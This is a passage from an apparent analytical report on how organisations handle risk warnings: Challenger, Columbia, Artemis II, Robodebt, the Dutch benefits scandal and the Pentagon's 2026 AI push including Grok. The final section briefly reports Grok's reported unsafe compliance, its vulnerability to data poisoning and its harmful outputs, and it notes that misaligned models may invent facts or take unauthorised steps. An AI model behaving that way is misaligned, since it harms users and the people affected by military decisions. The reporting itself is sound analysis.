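If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 250. The damage could also have come from NASA's leak checks on the joints, which from 1984 used air at higher pressure that could blow holes in the putty and let hot gas reach the rings. But even among the 15 flights that had the high-pressure check, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the 11 warmer ones.

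In a 1989 paper in the Journal of the American Statistical Association, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the 23 flights to estimate how the chance of damage to a seal changed with temperature. They combined this with estimates of how often damage would lead to a complete failure. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F, the temperature they used for Challenger's launch. Waiting until 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 per cent.

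These figures depend on extending a curve 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. Another statistician, Michael Lavine, pointed out in 1991 that other curves fit the same flights about as well and give different answers at 31°F. The data could therefore have shown the managers that cold was dangerous, but not exactly how dangerous. But the case for waiting did not need much precision. A delay that cut the risk by 11 percentage points would have been worth 11 per cent of whatever NASA stood to lose. The replacement orbiter alone cost about $1.7 billion, so the delay would have been worth about $187 million, not counting the value of seven lives.

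Mulloy, however, treated Thiokol's advice as a permanent rule that could stop launches all winter, so following it seemed far more disruptive than a delay of a few hours. His concern was reasonable for a programme that had promised frequent flights. But NASA could have waited for a warmer afternoon and argued about the rule later, much as the US government could have bought swine flu vaccine in 1976 without deciding at once to vaccinate people.

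### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. In his summary, working engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100 and managers at about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA had defended its low estimates of the risk in a study of the danger of launching plutonium on the shuttle. It argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

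The division between engineers and managers was not perfectly neat, because engineers also disagreed with each other. For the shuttle's main engines, the manufacturer's engineers estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while Marshall's engineers put it at 1 in 300 and NASA management at 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. For comparison, Feynman also had the record of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets of all kinds, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought that careful work might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000.

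Managers often cited the shuttle's earlier successes, but 24 safe flights were weak evidence about which estimate of the risk was right. If the chance of losing a shuttle on each flight was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 0.99^24, or about 79 per cent. If it was 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, the chance was 99.98 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should have given the managers' estimate a probability of only 56 per cent after 24 successes. It would have taken about 300 flights without a loss to make the engineers' estimate look doubtful.

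Feynman compared the shuttle's successful flights to surviving the first shot in Russian roulette, which "is little comfort for the next". A single loss is much stronger evidence, because it is 1,000 times as likely on the engineers' estimate as on management's. After Challenger, the whole record of 24 successes and one loss was almost 800 times as likely if the engineers were right. Damage short of disaster also helps to distinguish the estimates, and NASA had seen plenty of it before 1986.

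NASA lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, in 135 flights before the fleet retired in 2011, or about one every 68 flights. If the risk of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39 per cent. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been less than one in a million.

In 2011, NASA's own analysts reassessed the early flights and concluded that even the engineers had been too optimistic. They put the risk of losing the shuttle at about 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and about 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger. If these estimates are right, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss was only about 7 per cent. The analysts knew about faults that were discovered only after those flights. They estimated that, after many repairs, the risk had fallen to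 about 1 in 90 by the end of the programme.

### Normalisation of deviance

Feynman suggested that the managers had either exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding or sincerely believed their figure, which would mean they hardly communicated with their engineers. Historians and sociologists have since argued about the launch decision in similar terms.

In The Challenger Launch Decision (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had generally followed safety rules, though she had begun her research expecting to find that they had broken them to keep to the schedule. She explained the launch decision by the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster. Engineers and managers examined each case of erosion, explained it and judged it acceptable, and that judgement became the starting point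 for the next flight. The evidence reached them in pieces over several years, along with evidence of many other faults. In Vaughan's account, Marshall was applying its usual standard when it demanded numbers on 27 January, and Thiokol's charts did not meet it.

The Rogers Commission was harder on the managers. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission concluded that they "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous, and this view has dominated discussion of the accident. The commission also found that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, against the views of their own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. NASA had estimated the booster contract at $800 million when awarding it.

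Vaughan's account explains well why shuttles were still flying with the joint in 1986. Even Boisjoly had a "comfort basis" for flying at normal temperatures, because tests showed that the second ring stayed in contact for the first 0.17 seconds. Vaughan's account is less helpful for understanding the night of 27 January. NASA had grown used to damage at 53°F and above, but the engineers objected because the next morning would be far colder. Pressure from an important customer and the demand for proof of danger explain more of what happened that night.

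Calling the launch a "knowing gamble" could mean that managers expected a disaster or that they knowingly accepted a disputed risk. Mulloy is unlikely to have expected the crew to die, since he had nothing to gain from a disaster. But he and Reinartz knew that the contractor's engineers had advised against the launch, and they left this out of their call to Aldrich, who was responsible for the programme. Even if they sincerely thought the risk was small, they chose to accept it without telling him that it was disputed.

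### Columbia

NASA did not fly another shuttle until September 1988. By then Thiokol had redesigned the field joint, adding a third O-ring, heaters, and a metal lip to stop the joint from bending open. No booster joint failed in the remaining 110 flights. NASA also set up a new safety office at headquarters, put astronauts in management posts, and created a confidential system for reporting hazards. President Reagan took most commercial satellites off the shuttle, which relieved some of the pressure to launch.

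These changes fixed the joint but did not prevent a similar accident. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. When the shuttle returned on 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The original specification did not allow debris to strike the orbiter, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the flights with usable pictures. NASA had come to treat the damage as something to repair between missions. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank had hit a booster, and NASA launched two more shuttles, the second of them Columbia, without solving the problem.

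While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers did not pursue the requests. The engineers needed the pictures to find out whether the damage was serious, but managers wanted evidence of serious damage before asking for them. The board noted that engineers again had to prove that a situation was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had. It blamed NASA's organisational culture as much as the foam. The safety staff were supposed to be independent, but they still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their money.

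Charles Camarda, an engineer and astronaut, flew on the next shuttle mission, in July 2005. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (Camarda, 2026), he recalls that the crew asked NASA to remove a large foam ramp from the tank. Computer simulations had put the chance that the ramp would cause the loss of the shuttle at about 1 in 10,000, so NASA left it in place. Part of it came off during the launch and narrowly missed the wing. The near miss should have made NASA much less confident in the estimate, though it did not prove the estimate wrong.

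### How engineers can dissent now

After Columbia, NASA separated the people who judge technical safety from the people who have to meet the schedule. Its engineering, safety and medical "technical authorities" have their own chain of command and their own funding. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center, founded in 2003, can run tests and analysis without relying on the programme it is reviewing.

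NASA's management rules also include a procedure for formal dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it while still disagreeing, or file a dissent. If they file a dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, the points in dispute and what each recommends, then take the question to the next level of both the programme and the technical authority. A dissenter who loses can appeal level by level to the NASA Administrator, and the agency keeps a record of the decision.

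Under these rules, one formal dissent on 27 January 1986 would have forced Marshall to tell Aldrich about the seals. But someone would have had to file it, and when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, the engineers, who had just watched their own vice president change sides, stayed silent. The procedure also gives a dissenter only a hearing, and the official who hears the case can still go ahead.

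### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA faced another dispute of this kind before Artemis II, its first crewed flight around the Moon since the Apollo programme. The Orion capsule's heat shield is made of Avcoat, which chars and wears away to carry off heat. When the uncrewed Artemis I capsule returned in December 2022, its shield had lost chunks of charred material in more than 100 places. NASA concluded that the Avcoat was not porous enough to let out the gas that built up inside it, according to Moon Monday's *NASA preps to send astronauts to Luna*. The capsule had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and come down again, and the gas had cracked the material. Engineers had already fitted the same type of shield to the Artemis II capsule. An expert quoted in Scientific American said that a different shield would have caused "even further schedule slippage". NASA kept the shield and changed the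 capsule's return path.

Camarda, by then retired, was the best-known opponent of this plan. He argued that NASA's computer model could estimate when cracks would start but not whether they would grow until pieces broke off. He also wrote that 40 to 45 per cent of the larger pieces had come off during Artemis I's first dip, before the phase that NASA blamed, so a new path "would do little" to prevent the damage. The new shield was even less porous than the old one, and he thought this made it more likely to break up.

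Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, served on the team that NASA appointed to review the problem. In a CNN interview carried by KEYT, he called the shield "deviant" and said it was not one NASA would want to give its astronauts, but he thought the agency had "its arms around the problem". TechSpot reported that his doubts eased when he saw how closely the model matched the damage on Artemis I and the results of laboratory tests. The match was weaker evidence than it sounds, because NASA had adjusted the model to fit those same results. Feynman had made a similar criticism of the formula that Thiokol and NASA used for O-ring erosion.

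On 8 January 2026 NASA's new Administrator, Jared Isaacman, invited both men and two reporters to a meeting with the agency's engineers. Camarda complained that he had no chance to present his case and that Isaacman opened the meeting by announcing that the decision was final. According to the Ars Technica account quoted in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis 2 manned despite heat shield questions*, Isaacman did begin by accepting the plan to fly, and he hoped access to the experts would ease the critics' concerns. NASA's engineers also described what might happen if large pieces of the shield came away and exposed the structure underneath. Camarda dismissed this as a "Hail Mary", but it was more useful than asking whether the shield would crack, because it concerned whether the crew would survive if the model was wrong.

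Camarda also wrote that engineers had formally dissented years earlier from the change to the block design, and that programme leaders dismissed their objections. He said the leader of the review team had ruled out dissenting opinions in its report, and that NASA staff were afraid to speak publicly. These are one critic's claims, and Olivas, who sat on the team, supported the flight. Still, the dispute reached the Administrator and the newspapers months before the launch, whereas Thiokol's warning had not reached Aldrich.

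Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and brought its four astronauts home safely on 10 April. In October, NASA (2026) reported that further analysis had confirmed the heat shield performed as expected. The shield had lost charred material in nine places, compared with 103 on Artemis I (Lausson, 2026, *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes*).

The crew's safe return is weak evidence about the size of the risk, because even with a 1 in 20 chance of being lost, they would have come home 19 times out of 20. The damage count is better evidence. NASA expected the new path to reduce the damage, Camarda expected it to make little difference, and the number of damaged places fell by 91 per cent. NASA was therefore right about the most important technical point, although one flight cannot show that its model would be reliable for a different shield or path. The shuttle programme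 had kept flying despite damage to its seals, without such a test. Its managers raised the amount of erosion they would accept, whereas in 2026 NASA changed the flight path and then checked whether the damage had fallen.

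## Automated debt collection in Australia, 2015–2019

"Robodebt" is the popular name for an Australian government programme that used computers to reclaim money from people who had received welfare benefits. Its simple software compared two records, divided a figure by 26 and calculated a debt. It had nothing in common with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of a given time. Most of the people who warned against the programme were lawyers, tribunal members and front-line staff rather than scientists or engineers. They correctly said that the calculation was inaccurate and unlawful.

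A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The government that took office in 2022 set up a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which questioned ministers and officials and published much of what they had written to each other.

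### How averaging created false debts

The benefit an Australian can receive depends on their earnings each fortnight, which they report as they go. Tax office records showed what employers had paid each person over a year. The programme divided this annual figure by 26, treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight, and compared it with what they had reported.

A person might earn A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose the job and claim benefits for the next 13, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging their A$20,800 in earnings over the year records A$800 in every fortnight. In this example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

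| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings | Correct benefit | Benefit after averaging | False debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fortnight in work | A$1,600 | A$800 | None claimed | None claimed | None |
| Each fortnight out of work | A$0 | A$800 | A$500 | A$150 | A$350 |

This person owes nothing, but the computer calculates a debt of 13 × A$350 = A$4,550. The government could add a 10 per cent penalty, on the assumption that anyone with such a debt had failed to report a change in income. The Royal Commission called that "an extraordinary assumption", in a passage reproduced by the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia.

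Averaging is accurate for people whose pay never changes. For people who move in and out of work, its errors tend to favour the government, because these people claim benefits when they earn least, and averaging counts money they earned at other times as income in those fortnights. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the Royal Commission, noted in Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed to these errors because the tax year and the academic year cover different months.

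Before Robodebt, officials seldom used income averaging. When they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was steady, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023). Under Robodebt, they used it whenever a person did not answer a letter or could not supply better evidence. This reversed the burden of proof by requiring recipients to disprove a debt, sometimes with payslips from as far back as 2010.

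The department that designed the programme had tested averaging in 2014 and found that it produced a different debt from a manual calculation in just over 95 per cent of cases. That figure includes small differences, so it does not mean that 95 per cent of the debts were false, but the test did show that averaging was poor evidence of what anyone owed.

### The legal advice of 2014

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and recovered debts, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. Human Services officials proposed the programme in June 2014, in a paper stating that the law did not prevent it. They had misread a section that allows averaging only in particular circumstances. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts that Human Services meant to develop the idea alone, and that Social Services sought legal advice independently.

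Late in 2014 a Social Services lawyer advised that a debt calculated by averaging income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In January 2015 a senior colleague strongly advised Serena Wilson, a deputy head of the department, against the proposal. Social Services sent its objections to Human Services, where Mark Withnell, the manager in charge of checking payments, passed them to two subordinates with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". Their reply did not address the legal point, and Withnell redrafted the ministerial brief without mentioning averaging or a change in the law.

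Social Services restored part of the warning. The brief that Scott Morrison, the Minister for Social Services, signed on 20 February 2015 stated that the proposal would need new legislation, but did not make clear that averaging was the reason. The version that then went to the Cabinet committee on spending left out both averaging and the legal problem, and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved it on 25 March.

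The government could have asked Parliament to change the law, which would have made the debts lawful but no more accurate. However, the Senate might have refused. The head of Social Services, Finn Pratt, told the Royal Commission that officials chose savings proposals partly based on whether they were likely to pass the Senate. Morrison had publicly promised to be tough on welfare spending, and the brief he received proposed 866,857 checks and savings of about A$1 billion. Human Services could not check that many people if its staff had to obtain payroll records for each one.

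Officials therefore could not have removed income averaging, the fault in Robodebt, without also losing most of the expected savings. By contrast, NASA could have resolved the Thiokol engineers' objection to the Challenger launch by waiting for a warmer day.

### What the officials and ministers said

The two Human Services officials who developed the idea, neither of them a lawyer, said they believed the department had "always" calculated debts this way. The Royal Commission could not conclude that either had meant to mislead Cabinet, but it did conclude that Withnell had.

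Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, accepted that the Cabinet paper was misleading but called her failure to correct it an oversight. The commission thought this would be "extraordinary" for someone so experienced. It concluded that she had stayed silent because she knew that Morrison wanted the proposal and that the savings required averaging.

Morrison said officials had told him that averaging was an established practice, but the commission rejected this evidence as untrue. He also relied on a checklist in the Cabinet paper, which indicated that no legislation was needed. This defence is stronger, because a minister cannot personally check the law behind every budget measure, and this was one of 51 from his portfolio. But in February he had signed a brief stating that the law would have to change, and in March he presented a paper that implied the opposite. The commission found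 that, by not asking why the two documents differed, he had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison has rejected the findings against him.

Nobody had shown the warning to the other ministers on the committee, so they could not override it. The Royal Commission accepted that Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services, was entitled to rely on the assurance in the paper.

### Staff objections and tribunal rulings

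Human Services tried the process on 2,600 people in mid-2015. About 60 per cent did not respond, far more than the budget estimate had assumed, so the department would rely on the averaged figure in many more cases than planned. Officials drafted a report on the trial for Campbell, but Withnell decided that it would not go to her, according to an email that November. The commission thought that Campbell had either been told the results in person and preferred not to have them in writing, or had not been told because staff were afraid to give her bad news.

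Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw that the new process did not collect the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then more senior managers. The online version went live that July, and by December complaints had reached the newspapers. In January 2017 Taylor wrote directly to Campbell. The same day, Campbell emailed staff to assure them that the department had not changed how it assessed income. The commission found that Campbell did not engage with Taylor's concerns.

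People who disputed their debts could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several won. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt, which he later described to The Canberra Times as "a simple issue". He ordered Human Services to recalculate the debt in that case from fortnightly payroll records.

One of the department's lawyers concluded that Carney had made no legal error and there were no grounds for appeal. Human Services complied in that case but continued averaging in others. It argued that it could do so because tribunal members did not all agree and a ruling at this level did not bind other members. An appeal would have settled the question for everyone, but the department never took one to judgment. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, so neither the public nor other claimants could see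 how often the department was losing.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry of 2017

In early January 2017, Campbell's deputy, who was standing in for her, asked for legal advice on averaging. Human Services had been running the programme for 18 months without obtaining any. The Royal Commission found that Campbell stopped work on the advice when she returned because she was concerned that the Ombudsman might learn the programme was unlawful.

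The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, had just opened an inquiry. Officials from Social Services met his staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 advice. They then asked one of its authors for a second opinion. She wrote that averaging was acceptable as a "last resort". The Royal Commission found that this opinion was wrong and resulted from pressure by a colleague.

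When the Ombudsman's office asked for legal advice on averaging, Social Services sent only the new opinion. But Human Services had separately provided the brief that Morrison signed, and the Ombudsman's staff noticed that it mentioned legislation. Social Services then supplied the 2014 advice and falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to address the concerns raised in it.

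The Ombudsman's report, published that April, recommended better administration and did not challenge the legal basis of the programme. It gave considerable weight to a letter from Pratt, who wrote that Social Services was satisfied the programme met legal requirements. Pratt had not seen the 2014 advice and had not asked whether any existed. For the next two years both departments cited the report as independent support for the programme, although its account of the law largely repeated what one of them had told the Ombudsman.

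Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, made some changes, such as requiring staff to take a manual step before the computer could apply an averaged figure. But he believed that the Cabinet decision bound him to keep averaging. The Royal Commission accepted that he partly wanted to improve the system, but it also thought he was protecting the government from embarrassment. His office used information about individual recipients in the press to counter their complaints, which the commission called an abuse of power. By July 2017 he knew of at least two people who had died by suicide and whose families partly blamed the programme, but he did not order a full review.

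### The Solicitor-General's opinion

Legal warnings continued to reach the departments. In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks criticised the programme at a conference. Annette Musolino, Human Services' chief lawyer, emailed a summary to Campbell that evening, and Campbell did nothing of substance about it. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful. Social Services paid the bill but never asked for a final version, and the officials who should have taken the draft to the minister did not.

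In February 2019 a former recipient, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Human Services recalculated the debt within days, and the Royal Commission found that the department's strategy was to avoid a ruling on averaging. Around the same time, the Ombudsman proposed to discuss the programme's legality in a follow-up report. In March Renée Leon, who had succeeded Campbell at Human Services, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain", and the Ombudsman removed the passage.

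On 27 March 2019 the government's law firm advised in draft that Masterton was likely to win. It suggested seeking an opinion from a senior barrister, possibly the Solicitor-General, who gives the government its most authoritative legal opinions. The department took five months to prepare the request. The opinion arrived on 24 September and confirmed that the programme's use of averaging was unlawful.

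Leon did not tell her minister, Stuart Robert, until 29 October, and Social Services received the opinion on 7 November. Leon recalled that when she advised Robert to apologise, he said the government would "double down". The Royal Commission thought he probably used the phrase, but meant that the government would find other ways to recover debts. On 19 November Robert announced an end to debts based solely on averaging. He had earlier defended the programme with accuracy figures that the commission found he knew could not be right. He argued that Cabinet ministers must support government decisions in public, but the commission said this duty does not extend to false statements of fact.

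The doubt about Robodebt was much easier to resolve than the one about the hydrogen bomb, because the government could have asked the Solicitor-General in 2015, before it sent any letters. By 2017 the government had more to lose from the answer, because each month of income averaging had added debts it might have to refund, and officials who had vouched for the programme would have to explain why they had not asked sooner. This resembles escalation of commitment, but some officials were also protecting their careers.

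### Savings that never came

Budget papers from 2014–15 to 2021–22 credited the programme with A$4.77 billion of savings. It actually saved about A$406 million, and the government spent about A$971 million on running it and winding it up, a net loss of A$565 million. The savings estimates were weak even without the legal problem, because staff had already reviewed about 20,000 files for each year, and the Royal Commission thought those had probably yielded most of the real overpayments. The remaining files were likely to contain fewer and smaller debts. The online system also worked so badly that Human Services had to hire many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

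In 2020 the government cancelled the averaged debts, promised to refund what it had collected, and settled a class action. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised that June (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). The settlement paid recipients about A$112 million in 2022.

Evidence from the Royal Commission then led the claimants to reopen the case. They alleged misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or did not care whether they were. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set out a new agreement worth up to A$548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the court approved it on 23 June 2026, and A$475 million of the total is compensation. Headings in Beach's (2026) judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt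 settlement)*, include "fiasco in public administration" and "ministerial incompetence".

### The corruption inquiry

The Royal Commission secretly referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first decided to take no action. After complaints, an inspector found that the anti-corruption agency's head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and the agency reconsidered its decision. Its investigators held 35 days of private hearings in 2025.

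The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because some of their most important admissions would be inadmissible in a criminal court. It cleared Morrison, Campbell, Musolino and Catherine Halbert, a Social Services official, of corrupt conduct.

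These results narrow the Royal Commission's conclusions about deliberate deception, especially in Campbell's case. The programme was still unlawful, and a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also supports an important part of the earlier account, that officials first misled the department whose lawyers had objected and later misled the watchdog that might have acted on the objection.

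### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority ignored a similar warning in the same years. It paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked their entitlement later. Parents who had made small mistakes, or could not prove that they had paid their share of the fees, often had to repay a whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. A computer model selected which applications to check, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model learned from past cases, so it was more sophisticated than Robodebt's arithmetic, but officials decided what each family had to repay.

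In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, reviewed how it had treated families who had used a childcare agency in Eindhoven. The authority had stopped their benefits on suspicion of fraud. Palmen wrote in a memo that it had acted reprehensibly and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside, and the families waited years for compensation. The memo became public only in October 2020. That December a parliamentary inquiry concluded that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021.

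Dutch officials had a better legal excuse than the Australians. Until October 2019, the highest Dutch administrative court agreed that the law required parents to repay the whole benefit, whereas Australian tribunals had been ruling against income averaging since at least early 2017. But Palmen objected to how the authority had treated particular families, which the court's reading of the law did not justify. In December 2024 she became the junior minister responsible for compensating the victims.

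### New rules on automated decisions

The Royal Commission recommended a single legal framework for automated decisions in government. Departments would have to explain in plain language how a system works, give people a clear way to challenge its decisions, and let independent experts examine its rules. The commission also proposed a body to audit such systems. The government accepted these recommendations in 2023 and began consulting on a general law in 2024. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change to privacy law will require organisations, including federal agencies, to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make by computer using personal information.

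Other recommendations addressed the failure to pass on the warning. Under these, budget proposals would state whether they need a change in the law, and Cabinet would receive any legal advice on that question. Departments would also have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. The budget rules would have made Withnell's redrafting much harder, because ministers would have seen the 2014 advice itself.

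The Netherlands changed its benefits law in 2020 to let officials make exceptions in cases of hardship. It opened a public register of government algorithms in 2022, and in 2023 its data protection authority began coordinating the supervision of algorithms. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes software that assesses people's eligibility for public benefits as high-risk and therefore requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act might not have covered Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people.

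## The Pentagon's AI programme, Grok and Anthropic, 2026

Nobody can check a large language model the way anyone with a set of payslips could check Robodebt's arithmetic, because the model learns its behaviour from an enormous number of examples and even its developers cannot predict everything it will do. In January 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ordered the armed forces to adopt the newest models as fast as possible. Within two months the department had agreed to use Grok for classified work, although several groups of government experts had raised concerns about its safety. It had also banned Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, refused to allow two uses it considered unsafe.

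### The memo of 9 January

The Department of War (2026) set out its plan in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memo from its head, Pete Hegseth. He cited President Trump's policy of sustaining American "dominance" in AI and ordered seven projects. Several of them use agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step.

| Project | Aim |
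|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Find new ways of fighting with and against AI, using elite units and technology companies |
| Agent Network | Build agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve simulations of combat |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Make deterrence more flexible |
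| GenAI.mil | Give three million staff access to leading commercial models |
| Enterprise Agents | Build agents for office work |

Hegseth gave each project six months to show its users a first result, and every service and command 30 days to name three more projects. New commercial models were to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and the department would choose suppliers partly on their ability to do this. Within 180 days, the standard terms for AI contracts were to allow "any lawful use" of the product. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth wanted to remove obstacles in several areas, including testing and certification.

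He also wrote that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers or users intend. A poorly aligned model might invent a fact to finish a task, or take a step nobody had authorised.

The claim compares the loss from delay, D, with the expected loss that a pause would prevent, (p − q)L, but Hegseth estimated neither. He wrote that military AI "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future", but gave no study or example to show how large the loss from delay would be. The memo has a classified annex, which he said covers further initiatives.

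The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* offers some evidence for moving quickly. It reports that a Navy program cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes, and that Chinese procurement documents show the People's Liberation Army testing AI for finding targets on land, at sea and in space. But the Navy's time savings are a benefit of having AI at all. If a new model were delayed by two months, the forces could keep using the previous one and would lose only the new model's advantage over it during that time.

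Suppose a new model has a 1 in 50 chance of containing a serious fault, and two more months of testing would catch three quarters of such faults. The testing lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points, so it is worth doing if the fault would do more than about 67 times as much harm as the delay. For a program that drafts supply orders, a fault might do only a few times as much harm as the delay, and Hegseth would be right. For one that helps to choose targets, a fault could kill hundreds of civilians, and he would probably be wrong unless an enemy would gain something comparable from the delay. His memo applies the same rule to all seven projects.

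Delay does more harm in wartime, and by April the United States was in what an appeals court called "an active military conflict". But three million people using the same few models are exposed to the same faults, like missile-defence battle groups that all run the same program. A fault that would be minor in one office could then affect the whole department at once.

Hegseth ordered officials to measure how fast they deployed AI, how much their staff used it and how it affected missions. He also wanted tests of whether models were "objective", by which he meant free of ideological bias. He did not ask for a count of errors or unsafe behaviour, so the department would more easily notice if it had moved too slowly than if it had moved too fast.

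The Navy later adopted the same trade-off in its "Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence". According to The Decoder, the Navy wants to run language models and agents aboard warships, where they must keep working even if an enemy cuts communications. Nobody ashore could then correct a faulty model, which is close to the situation Parnas described for missile defence in 1985. The crew could still switch the model off if they noticed the fault in time.

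### The warnings about Grok

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, an AI company that Elon Musk founded. In July 2025 xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. That September the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, offered Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency. In the announcement, the agency's purchasing chief, Josh Gruenbaum, said that wide access to advanced AI was essential to Trump's promise to win "the global AI race".

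Several groups inside the government examined Grok and raised concerns before the Pentagon approved it for classified work in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) describes four of them, relying mostly on unnamed sources.

| Who raised concerns | What they reportedly found | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's AI office, under President Biden | Training data that was hard to trace, weak safeguards, and too little effort by xAI to attack its own model and find its flaws | Unnamed people |
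| National Security Agency, November 2024 | Security concerns that other models, including Claude, did not raise | Unnamed people familiar with a classified review |
| A General Services Administration team that studies AI | "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" | A quotation from the team's report; unnamed people on who received it |
| The Pentagon's responsible-AI team | Safety problems, and doubts about whether Grok met government ethics standards | Unnamed people |

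People who had reviewed Grok for the government also told the newspaper that it was unusually vulnerable to "data poisoning", in which someone plants false or biased material in the data a model learns from. An enemy could influence the model's answers this way without breaking into any military computer.

The public cannot judge how serious these findings were. The National Security Agency's review was 15 months old when the Pentagon approved Grok for classified work, and xAI had released newer versions since. The General Services Administration's finding concerned "unguarded configurations", which presumably means Grok without extra filters, so a buyer might have reduced the problem by adding some. But the agency had kept Grok off USAi, a site where federal employees try out models, largely because of safety concerns. Officials there were told to add xAI's logo anyway, so the site showed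 the logo without offering the model.

Some of Grok's faults were public. Warren (2026), in a letter to Hegseth, cited news reports that Grok had produced antisemitic messages and that hundreds of thousands of its users' private conversations had appeared in Google searches. She also cited researchers' estimate that it had generated more than three million sexual images, including more than 23,000 of children. These failures suggest that xAI had weak control over what its product did, though they do not show that Grok would give bad military advice.

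The warnings seem to have reached more senior officials than Thiokol's did in 1986. Futurism's *Dark Horse*, which draws on the same unnamed sources, reports that the concerns reached Ed Forst, the head of the General Services Administration. The Pentagon team also sent its memos up the chain of command, though the Journal does not report whether Hegseth saw them.

Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, left in mid-February 2026. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that he resigned partly because he thought safety and governance had become an afterthought. Johnson did not confirm this and referred the newspaper to a LinkedIn post praising his team for delivering in "impossible situations".

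### Why the Pentagon approved it

On 23 February, Axios reported that xAI and the Pentagon had agreed to use Grok in classified systems. The warnings came before that decision, according to the opening paragraphs of the Journal's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026).

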